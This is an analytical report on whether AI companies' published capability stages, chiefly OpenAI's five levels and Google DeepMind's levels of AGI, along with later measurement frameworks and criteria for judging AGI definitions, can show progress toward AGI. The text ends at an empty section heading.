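# Can progress toward AGI be judged from the capability stages AI companies publish?

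## What the companies have published and what is being asked of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Several companies say they are trying to build it, and some have publicly described the path to it, either as a series of named stages or as milestones with dates. Their executives then announce which stage the newest system has reached. Whether a higher stage can be taken as a sign that AGI is closer depends on what the companies wrote about the stages and on what exactly a reader wants to learn from them.

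Most of the systems in question are large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behavior comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules. Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing, then train it further to answer questions, reason through problems and use tools such as a web browser. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made such models famous. Developers also use them to build agents, AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step instruction. An agent can book a trip, for example, while a chatbot would only explain how.

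The term AGI is older than any of these systems. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about technology and future wars. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and that people could use in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed." But the term spread through other people. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in 2002 or so he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI and thought their working title, "Real AI," too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence." Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. Legg now works at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and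 colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001.

Goertzel and Pennachin's book emphasizes learning. An AGI, in their sense, has some self-understanding and self-control and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built. OpenAI's charter, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, emphasizes work, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A system that did most of today's paid jobs but could not pick up a new one without retraining might meet OpenAI's definition but not Goertzel and Pennachin's. OpenAI's wording has also varied. A 2024 copy of its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans." *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but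 does not define AGI.

### OpenAI's five levels

The best-known set of stages is OpenAI's five levels of AI, which the company presented to employees at an all-hands meeting on July 9, 2024. Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI had drawn up the levels, and the company planned to share them with investors and others outside. The levels became public two days later, when Bloomberg reported on them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024) has the opening of the story, and Gulf News' *OpenAI develops system to track progress toward human-level AI* has more of the text.

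Bloomberg published two versions of the wording of OpenAI's levels. One is an OpenAI document with a short label for each level, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* reprints. The other, in Bloomberg's article, describes some of the levels more fully.

| Level | Name | Label in OpenAI's document | Description in Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in July 2024, which can converse with people |
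| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

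The two versions do not always describe the same achievement. A program that clicks a single button takes an action, but that is far from working unsupervised for several days. The gap is wider at Level 4, since a good search engine can "aid in invention" without inventing anything. *The 5 steps OpenAI thinks will lead to AI building and running companies* (Griffin, 2024) quotes Olivier Toubia, a business professor at Columbia. He thought that Innovators, the Level 4 systems, were in some ways already here because people were using ChatGPT to generate ideas and write code. The short label gives his view some support, but OpenAI, looking at the same products, told its staff that it was at Level 1.

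OpenAI's executives said the company was on the first level and about to reach the second. At the same meeting, they demonstrated a research project involving GPT-4, then the company's main model, that OpenAI believed showed new skills approaching human reasoning. Bloomberg attributed this account to an unnamed person familiar with the discussion.

None of the reports gives a measurable threshold for deciding whether a system has reached a level. They also give no dates and name no one outside OpenAI who would check the company's judgment of its own progress. Who decides had financial consequences at the time. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that under OpenAI's structure its own board determined when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses to OpenAI's technology would not extend to such a system.

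OpenAI called the levels a work in progress that it could change, and said it would gather feedback from employees, investors and its board. Griffin also quotes a July 2024 post on X in which the company said it was "developing levels" to track AI progress and would share more soon. A search found no public OpenAI document that sets out the five levels.

Altman has recited the five levels in public, though. Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level Three AI* reports that he went through them about two weeks after OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained specifically to reason at length before answering. He did so again at the company's developer conference, according to the transcript in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024), where he added the word "roughly" and said that with o1 the company had clearly got to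 level two. The chief executive therefore stands behind the scheme in public, but an outsider cannot look up the criteria and apply them.

### Other stages, and scales that measure danger

Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels in November 2023, before OpenAI published its own. Their levels run from "emerging" to "superhuman" and rank systems by how well they perform compared with people. OpenAI has since added dated milestones. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that the company plans to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic published grades of research automation, which describe how large a part its Claude models play in the company's own AI research.

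Safety thresholds look similar to capability stages but serve a different purpose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. It grades a model's abilities in particular areas by how dangerous they are, and the grades "high" and "critical" trigger the heaviest precautions. A system that could only break into computer networks could earn a very high grade for danger and still be useless at almost everything else people do.

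The two kinds of scale overlap on AI research. According to the video commentary *OpenAI: ‘We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning’*, the 2024 version of the framework rated a model as critical if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously, because it might set off an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems build better AI systems at a runaway pace. Altman had just told the developer conference that an AI materially better than all of OpenAI at AI research would feel like a new milestone. A company can therefore treat the same ability as both a goal and a danger. But a danger rating is a reason for precautions, and gives little information about how many other human abilities the model still lacks.

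### Three questions in one

At the conference Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, asked Altman how close the company was to AGI. Altman replied that the word had become "so overloaded" that OpenAI was trying to stop using it as a general term, then discussed the levels. The reply was reasonable, but Altman began with where OpenAI ranked on the levels when Weil had asked how far it was from AGI. People who judge progress from stages often do the same, treating three questions as one: whether a system has reached a stage, whether reaching it brings AGI nearer, and how much remains afterward.

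Tests could settle whether a system has reached a stage, provided that someone has specified which tests. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Level 2's mention of people with doctorates suggests a benchmark, but the definition does not say which problems count as basic, how many of them a system must solve, or which doctorates it means. The result depends heavily on these choices. Soon after o1 appeared, its preview version scored 7.7% on SciCode, a benchmark of coding problems drawn from scientific research. The maker of the video commentary did not count this against Level 2 because he thought the benchmark looked more like a test for Level 4. He may have been right, but OpenAI's wording gives no way to tell. Axios had already warned in July that "human-level problem solving" could prove as tough to specify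 as AGI.

Passing a fair test for a level would be progress toward AGI only if that level lies on the way to AGI, and the scheme leaves this open. Goldman pointed out that the term AGI appears nowhere on the list, so AGI might arrive at Level 4, Level 5, or some Level 6 that OpenAI has not described. At the conference, Altman doubted that most of his audience would call a Level 3 system AGI, and he said that speeding up scientific discovery was, for him, a very important part of having AGI, which points to somewhere around Level 4. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the upper levels already describe superintelligence, meaning intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds, and that even Level 2 arguably qualifies if the system thinks faster than we do. Toubia complained that, except for reasoning, the stages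 have more to do with business uses than with science.

People also disagree about whether large language models can lead to AGI. In 2024 Axios described optimists who expected AGI to grow directly out of these models as developers made them bigger and trained them better, and skeptics who expected the approach to stall before it reached human-level reasoning. An optimist would see each new stage as progress toward AGI, but a skeptic who thinks language models cannot reach it can accept that a system has become a better agent and still deny that AGI is any closer.

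The levels also don't show how much progress remains, and better tests for each level would not change that. They form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of its ranks but not the size of the steps between them. If all you know is that a runner came third in a race, you know that two people beat her, but not whether she finished half a second or twenty minutes behind the winner. Because the levels are numbered, people may subtract them, as Quartz did when its report on the five levels put OpenAI "four steps away" from human-level AI. Four is the right count if Level 5 is the goal, but the count doesn't show whether the steps will take two years or forty, or whether the last one is harder than the other three combined.

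Altman apparently did not think the steps were equal. He expected OpenAI to reach agents in the "not distant future" and said he felt a little less certain about the leap from there to AI that speeds up discovery, though he did not expect it to take long. He also described progress as one smooth exponential curve and said people would probably never agree on when AGI had arrived. If he is right about the curve, the levels are points someone chose to label on it, and the spacing between them is arbitrary.

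Supporters of stages, including Altman, say a sequence of abilities is easier to discuss and track than one overloaded word. Critics say the companies may only have replaced one vague word with several, and Goldman suspected that this suited OpenAI well enough. Burnell and colleagues think that progress can be measured but that, as of March 2026, there was "no clear framework" for doing it, even though their own laboratory had published its levels more than two years earlier. They want private test tasks, comparisons with a broad sample of adults, and independent audits of the results.

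## The case for measuring progress by stages

Supporters of stages usually begin by objecting to the idea of AGI as a single threshold, because it limits people to arguing about whether a system has crossed it, and they don't agree on where it is. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best chatbots were already AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Someone using the definition in OpenAI's charter would have disagreed, even if they accepted all the same facts about the chatbots.

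Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, tried to get around this by placing each definition on a scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI is "Emerging AGI," the lowest of five levels for general systems. Legg's AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, is one level up. A system that met OpenAI's definition would be at about the fourth level. People who define AGI differently can still agree on which level a system has reached, and policymakers can write rules that refer to a level without first deciding what AGI is.

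Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also thought that levels would make claims easier to check. In their paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, they wrote that a critic can show that a system has not reached a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

### Six principles for a definition

Before drawing up the levels, Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI or similar ideas. The oldest was the Turing test of 1950, in which a person tries to tell from a written conversation whether the other party is a machine. They drew six principles from this review.

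They would judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think like a person. They chose this approach partly because scientists have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious, but can see whether it solves a problem.

They also wanted any definition of AGI to require both generality (the range of things a system can do) and performance (how well it does them). This was their answer to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. A model that will attempt any programming or math problem but often gets it wrong does not yet perform well enough to count as an AGI, despite its range.

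The third principle limits the tasks to cognitive ones. Robots lag behind other AI systems, and Morris and colleagues thought physical skill makes a system more general but is not necessary for AGI. They did require metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking, which includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A general system has to be able to learn because no developer can prepare it for every possible use in advance.

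Under the fourth principle, a system counts as AGI once it has shown that it can do the tasks, even if nobody has put it to work. A system that could do a lawyer's job would qualify even in a country that bans it from practicing. The fifth principle is ecological validity, which means that test tasks should resemble things people value in real life. To meet it, researchers may have to give up some tests that are easy to score automatically.

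The last principle is to describe the path to AGI, not just its end, and Morris and colleagues cited self-driving cars as a precedent. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. In their view, these levels allowed clear discussion of policy and progress, and levels of AGI could do the same. They intended each AGI level to come with its own tests, a list of the risks that appear at that level, and an account of how people would work with such a system.

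In *From AGI to ASI*, a more recent paper from the same laboratory, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of a path by treating machine intelligence as a continuum that runs well past human level. They think AI may change society through a series of breakthroughs instead of one big step when AGI arrives. If so, knowing only whether a system is AGI would be of limited use, even if everyone agreed on the definition.

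### The grid and the separate scale of autonomy

The levels of AGI form a grid, with rows for levels of performance and two columns for narrow and general systems. Narrow systems are built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
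|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculators | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
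| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue in chess, AlphaGo in Go | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the people in the comparison group. From Level 2 upward, that group consists only of adults who have the relevant skill. For instance, a system's English writing is compared with that of literate adults who are fluent in English.

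A system earns a level in the general column only if it reaches the required performance on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues therefore put the chatbots of September 2023 at Level 1 (Emerging). They judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including math and getting facts right. They asked developers to publish each model's full mix of levels when releasing it, so that users would know where it was weak.

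The researchers estimated the placements themselves and called them approximate. For example, they rated DALL-E 2 Expert because its images were better than most people could draw, but not Exceptional because it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They added that it might only be Competent in practice, since most users did not know how to write instructions that got the best results.

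The grid also divides performance into five levels but generality into only two, narrow and general. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality as well, the highest for a system that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. Their criticism seems right, because breadth comes in degrees. A model that handles forty kinds of office work is broader than one that handles four, but the grid can't show the difference.

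Morris and colleagues used a separate scale for autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person directing it. At Level 0, people do everything. At the next five levels, AI serves as a tool, a consultant that helps when asked, a collaborator on equal terms, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and an agent that works fully autonomously. Greater ability makes the higher levels feasible, but people still choose which level to use. For example, even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a learner may need one that can't, and some people will want to drive for fun. The researchers thought an Emerging AGI would probably make a good consultant. They expected full autonomy to become feasible only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, so an "agent" in their sense has to be far more capable than many of the products companies now sell as agents.

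### Grading an invented system

To see how the grid works, suppose that testers have chosen ten tasks and compared a system with skilled adults on each one.

| Task | System's percentile |
|---|---|
| Translating a business letter | 99 |
| Writing a short essay | 96 |
| Summarizing a long report | 94 |
| Writing a short computer program | 93 |
| Answering medical questions | 92 |
| Solving exam problems in math | 91 |
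| Planning a conference | 70 |
| Settling a dispute between coworkers | 55 |
| Learning a new board game by playing it | 30 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 15 |

The system reaches the 90th percentile on six tasks and the 50th on eight. If "most tasks" means more than half, it is an Expert AGI. If it means at least 80%, the system is only Competent. At 90% it drops to Emerging, because it would need nine results at or above the 50th percentile and has eight. (This assumes that even its worst results are as good as an unskilled person's.)

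Morris and colleagues' wording allows all three grades. They define the levels by performance on "most" tasks, and they would accept a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark. But they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage," though probably not 100%, since people aren't good at everything either. They choose not to name a figure and call the matter an open research question.

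The choice of figure also affects which improvements count as progress. Suppose the developers raise the system's board-game result from the 30th percentile to the 50th. Under the 90% rule, the system moves up from Emerging to Competent. Under the simple majority rule, it stays an Expert, even though it has become noticeably better at learning.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the testers replace the conference and the dispute with two more writing tasks, and the system scores 95 on both, it has eight results above the 90th percentile. Under the 80% rule, it moves from Competent to Expert without changing. Testers could also make some tasks compulsory. The definition of a general system includes learning new skills, so they could reasonably rate this one no higher than Emerging until it gets better at learning, whatever its other scores. Morris and colleagues listed which tasks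 to include and whether to make any compulsory as questions that benchmark designers would have to answer.

This makes a claimed level harder to refute than they suggested. If a system can fail some tasks and keep its level, a critic who finds ten failures needs to know whether ten is too many. But the grid at least lets two people who grade the imaginary system differently see that they disagree about a pass mark, which is easier to resolve than a disagreement about what intelligence is.

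### What the 2026 framework adds

Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark in 2023 because they thought the job was too complex and wanted people from other organizations and disciplines to take part. Burnell and colleagues took up part of that work in March 2026. Their group included Morris, Dafoe and Legg, three of the eight authors from 2023.

They began with the question of which abilities to test. Drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, they listed ten faculties. Eight are basic:

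- perception, taking in information from the senses or from text;
- generation, producing text, speech or actions;
- attention, focusing on what matters;
- learning, acquiring new knowledge and skills;
- memory, storing and retrieving information;
- reasoning, drawing valid conclusions;
- metacognition;
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues call the list a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit it.

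Testing has three steps. First, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Some tasks should be easy for people, because AI systems can fail at things that people find simple, and the formats should vary so that a system can't do well just by being good at one, such as multiple choice. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The evaluators then calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The resulting profile shows the system's position on each of the ten faculties, and therefore its jaggedness, or how uneven its abilities are.

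The second step produces a human baseline by measuring how specified people perform on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school (high school in the US), whereas the 2023 framework compared systems with skilled adults. A system that writes code better than 60% of programmers would be at the 60th percentile of skilled adults. If only a tenth of the new sample can program, the same system beats the nine-tenths who can't and 60% of the rest, which puts it at the 96th percentile. Using percentiles from the 2026 framework in the 2023 grid will therefore make some systems look much more expert than they are.

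The profile also drops "most" at the top level, where a system has to keep up with people on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags on even one of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median on all ten (one half to the tenth power). People who score well on one faculty tend to score well on others, so the true share is higher, but still less than half.

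Some of the old difficulty remains within each faculty, because evaluators have to combine many task results into one score for memory or attention, and the score depends on how they combine them. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation and statistical models that estimate a test-taker's underlying ability, but don't choose between them. They want evaluators to report how uncertain each score is, partly because a model can give very different answers when it does the same task twice.

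They would also test whole systems, including the harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory. This is closer to how people use AI, but a model may appear more intelligent only because it has a better harness. For example, if the system can go online, a test of historical memory may end up measuring how well it searches the web.

So far, Burnell and colleagues have published three profiles, all of hypothetical systems, and a limited search found no published profile of a real one. They considered existing benchmarks, including the AGI score in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), inadequate for producing such profiles because earlier efforts did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. To fill the gaps, they announced a public competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Entrants designed tests for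 learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from Eros Innovation, reports that GAUGE's designers ran the test on eight leading models. Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games whose rules or goals change partway through, won a prize for tests of executive functions. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, its co-designer zxsimon describes a game in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. The model wrote that this was a critical mistake but kept building.

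Five people tried Turn Bench's battle games and found them trivial. This suggests that the models' failures are real weaknesses, but five testers are far from a representative sample, so their results can't be used to calculate percentiles. zxsimon also warns against assuming in advance that doing well on such a test means doing well at real work.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released another test on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a reliability test with 544 prompts. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the prompts are simple, everyday questions that a model should get right every time. The test is relevant to the problem of inconsistent answers, but its reliability score doesn't provide a profile of the ten faculties.

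Burnell and colleagues describe the 2023 levels as important stages and keep the idea that intelligence has several dimensions. But they say it remains unclear how to tell how far AI systems are from matching human abilities, and much of their framework adds things the levels lacked, such as a list of abilities to test and a specified group of people to compare with. In effect, they concede that the levels did not measure progress on their own.

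### What would make a stage count as evidence

Together, the two papers set strict conditions. Morris and colleagues would accept a level if a system passed a very high share of a broad benchmark that included metacognition and resembled real tasks. Testers would have to keep adding new tasks until the only failures left were too specialized to matter in practice. Burnell and colleagues would add their private tasks, outside audits and human baseline. They think even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. An executive's announcement that a model has reached the next level falls far short of these conditions, as do DeepMind's own placements from 2023.

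A critic might accept all this and still object to the comparison with cars. The driving levels describe who is responsible for the driving. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching in some conditions but must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as one part of a city. A robotaxi that works only in a few carefully mapped districts is therefore at Level 4, while a driver-assistance system that works on almost any road under supervision is at Level 2. Yet the robotaxi's maker may have more work left than the assistance system's maker before its cars can drive themselves everywhere. If levels of AGI are like this, a system at a higher level may not be closer to AGI.

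The best reply is that Morris and colleagues measure responsibility separately, on their autonomy scale, while their grid ranks systems by how well they perform compared with people. They apply the grid to cars and conclude that a vehicle at driving Level 5 would probably be a Level 4 or 5 narrow AI, because it would drive extremely well and do nothing else. They take only the benefit of a shared vocabulary from the driving levels, and that benefit does not depend on the two scales measuring the same thing.

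This works for DeepMind's grid, where moving up a level requires greater ability, but less well for OpenAI's five levels, which combine problem-solving skill and permission to act for a user in a single scale. Neither system specifies how far apart its levels are. Morris and colleagues warned that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that a system that learns how to learn might move up much faster.

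## The case against reading progress from company stages

Some critics doubt that company stages measure progress at all. They object that companies word the stages loosely, attach no fixed tests to them and grade their own systems. They also object that progress toward AGI can't be measured when nobody has established where AGI begins. A company could deal with the first objection, for example by publishing an excellent test for every stage, and still have no answer for someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2023.

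### Levels that may come out of order

The Effective Altruism Forum post that found superintelligence in OpenAI's levels was written in 2024 from Bloomberg's account alone. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence is a mind like ours but faster, quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, and collective superintelligence combines many lesser intelligences. In these terms, a Level 2 system would arguably be a speed superintelligence, a Level 4 system might be a quality superintelligence if it produced innovations that people had missed, and a Level 5 system would be a collective superintelligence.

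But a system that did all the work of a small bakery would also be doing the work of an organization, and it wouldn't have to outperform the best human minds at anything. The Forum author conceded that OpenAI might only mean systems as capable as people or human organizations. Bloomberg's wording fits both the bakery system and a superintelligence, so the top of the scale could be either of two very different levels of capability.

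The author's more damaging objection is that an AI system might not reach the levels in order. Many people can act reliably on someone else's behalf but can't solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate. Many organizations run grocery stores, taxi companies and factories without anyone who has a doctorate. An AI system might therefore be able to run a taxi company (Level 5) but not solve problems at a doctoral level (Level 2). The author, writing before GPT-5 was released, could imagine it reaching Level 5 but not Level 4, or Level 4 but not Level 3. The author saw the five descriptions as "conceptually distinct possible applications, pathways, or outcomes" rather than levels.

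If that is right, the levels are not even an ordinal scale. Someone who hears that a system is at Level 4 can't assume it also does what Levels 2 and 3 require. OpenAI could solve this by requiring a system at each level to pass all the lower ones, so the taxi company's AI would stay at Level 1 until it could handle doctoral problems. But then the order would come from OpenAI's rule and would not help anyone predict which ability developers will achieve next.

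### Who gains from the grade

The Forum author suspected that the levels were mainly a marketing technique. Goldman worried similarly in Fortune (2024) that the five tiers might make OpenAI's progress toward AGI look systematic and based on metrics. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, both longtime critics of the AI industry, extend the criticism to the idea of AGI itself in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They argue that AGI has no precise meaning and that people define it mostly in ways that suit their own business arrangements or fringe ideologies. As an example, they quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it.

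A stage gets much of its importance from the goal it is supposed to lead to. An AI system that can take actions is a useful product, but if its maker calls it the third of five steps to AGI, it sounds like a sign that something enormous is coming. Hanna and Bender say such promises have political effects. In their view, promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, the AI infrastructure project announced with President Trump in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives had passed. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the tech industry, calls AGI central to the companies' pitch to investors, and OpenAI planned to show investors its five levels.

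Hanna and Bender also mention a precise definition. In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check that, but profit doesn't reliably measure capability. A company might earn that much from a narrow product that many people want, and a system that outperformed everyone at everything would earn nothing if its owner gave it away.

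A motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that a company has exaggerated, and Hanna and Bender offer no way to tell empty claims from sound ones.

### Six criteria for judging a definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher in Mexico, proposes judging definitions of AGI before judging systems by them. The main question is whether independent evaluators could use a definition to settle whether a system meets it, even when some of the people involved have a stake in the answer. The paper scores definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria and adds a sixth, unscored criterion, an audit of who controls the definition.

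| Criterion | What it asks | DeepMind's levels | OpenAI's charter definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, operationalizability | Could competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result? | Partial | Partial |
| C2, generality | Does it require breadth across fields chosen in advance, or success in conditions the system was not prepared for? | High | Partial |
| C3, autonomy | Does it make clear whether the system has to act on its own? | High | Partial |
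| C4, reference standard | Does it specify whom or what the system has to match? | Partial | Partial |
| C5, stability | Will the rule mean the same thing later, with a record of any changes? | Partial | Partial |
| C6, governance | Who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who outside can check it, and who can change it? | Audit only | Audit only |

DeepMind's levels score high on generality because the grid treats breadth as a separate dimension. They also score high on autonomy, although they don't require it, because the criterion only penalizes definitions that don't address it. A definition that explicitly accepted systems with no independence would score just as high. The levels get a partial score on C1 because Morris and colleagues described what a good benchmark would be like but didn't provide one. The charter definition gets partial scores throughout, mostly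 because whoever applies it has to decide details such as which occupations to include.

For C6, Aguilera Briones records that OpenAI could gain from either verdict on AGI. Announcing that AGI had arrived might help the company raise money, while holding off could reduce its exposure to regulation and contractual consequences. Aguilera Briones also notes that DeepMind's researchers placed their own employer's systems on the grid, but insists that an interest in the verdict does not make a definition false. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine the audit's results into one number, because a definition's technical strength could then hide the fact that only its author is allowed to apply it.

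To demonstrate the criteria, Aguilera Briones examined the argument, common from 2023 to 2025, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Someone who defines AGI by task performance could accept this if the tasks were broad enough. *A Definition of AGI* also uses a well-educated adult as the standard, but requires a system to match that adult across ten areas of ability. The systems tested for that paper failed because they had serious weaknesses in long-term memory. Using a well-educated adult as the standard therefore led to opposite conclusions about the same systems, and better information about the systems would not have resolved the conflict.

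Aguilera Briones recommends settling the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and the certifier before anyone announces a verdict, but doesn't propose a new definition. Under a further recommendation, called "definitional sovereignty", governments should be able to challenge, certify and revise such definitions through publicly accountable institutions instead of just adopting the ones AI companies write.

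The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows how much certification can matter. In October 2025, they announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which had previously been the only judge. In April 2026, they changed the contract again so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. Aguilera Briones warns that the public documents don't explain why. Microsoft could renegotiate, but a government that had written OpenAI's definition of AGI into its laws could not.

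One person chose the definitions, wrote the rules and did all the scoring, which Aguilera Briones admits is a weakness. Nobody knows yet whether other evaluators would reach the same results. The criteria are also meant for settling whether AGI has arrived, and Aguilera Briones says that forecasters should weigh them differently. A forecaster might reasonably care less about who wrote a definition, but still needs a clear test and a stable rule, because a forecast that a company will reach Level 4 by 2028 is of little use unless people can tell in 2028 whether it came true.

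### OpenAI's five levels under the same rules

The scores below are this report's own, made by applying the rules in Aguilera Briones's paper to OpenAI's five levels as Bloomberg reported them. Aguilera Briones did not score those levels.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1, operationalizability | Partial | A system can clearly fail some levels (for instance, by stopping after an hour at Level 3), but there is no test or pass mark |
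| C2, generality | Low | A system could apparently qualify as an Innovator by inventing things in a single field |
| C3, autonomy | Partial | Level 3 implies independent action for several days, but Level 4 leaves open how much people may help |
| C4, reference standard | Partial at Levels 2 and 3, low at Levels 4 and 5 | Level 2 names people with doctorates and Level 3 gives a rough length of time, but Level 5 could mean any organization |
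| C5, stability | Low | Two wordings were in circulation from the start, and OpenAI could change the levels without leaving a public record |
| C6, governance | Audit only | OpenAI's leaders wrote the levels, planned to show them to investors, announce which one the company has reached and can revise them; no outsider has a role in certifying the result |

Some of these scores are close calls. For C1, a partial score means that a procedure exists but has gaps, while a low score means that the definition gives no possible way to fail. OpenAI's levels fall between the two. They get a partial score here because Aguilera Briones gave the charter definition a partial score for being measurable in principle. Another scorer might also rate Level 5 higher by treating "an organization" as a real standard that needs more detail.

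Even with a more generous score there, the levels do worse than the charter definition on generality and stability. By these rules, they are harder to apply than that definition, although Altman presented them as a better way to talk about progress than the overloaded word "AGI."

Suppose OpenAI announced that it had reached Level 4 because a model had invented a new glue. Other laboratories could make and test the glue, but they would have to rely on OpenAI's judgment that it qualified as Level 4. They could not work out whether one invention is enough, whether the model also has to invent things outside chemistry, or how much the company's chemists were allowed to help. If OpenAI later decided that Level 4 took ten inventions, outsiders could not tell that the requirement had changed, because they would have no earlier public version to compare it with.

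### What an interested company can still prove

A defender of company stages can accept all this and still cite the glue example. OpenAI would benefit if people believed the glue worked, but a competitor could still test it. A company's interests are a reason not to take its word for something, but people don't have to take its word when they can check the claim. DeepMind's levels are another example, because they score high on two of the five criteria even though researchers at an AI company wrote them.

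The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 produced claims of both kinds. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, stated that "AGI has arrived," and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said something similar. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. But Astra also took ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without written instructions. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, ran its own evaluation. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. People can argue about which harness is fairer, but they know what they are arguing about. (ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.)

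This is a good argument that a company can publish usable stages. It doesn't justify relying on OpenAI's levels as reported, because none of them is as definite as a benchmark score. OpenAI could fix most of the problems and still write the levels itself if it published a test for each level in advance, kept old versions available and let someone else do the grading. Even then, it would have an advantage that is hard to remove, because it knows what its unreleased models can do and could announce a demanding new test that its next model already passes.

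### Three meanings of "general"

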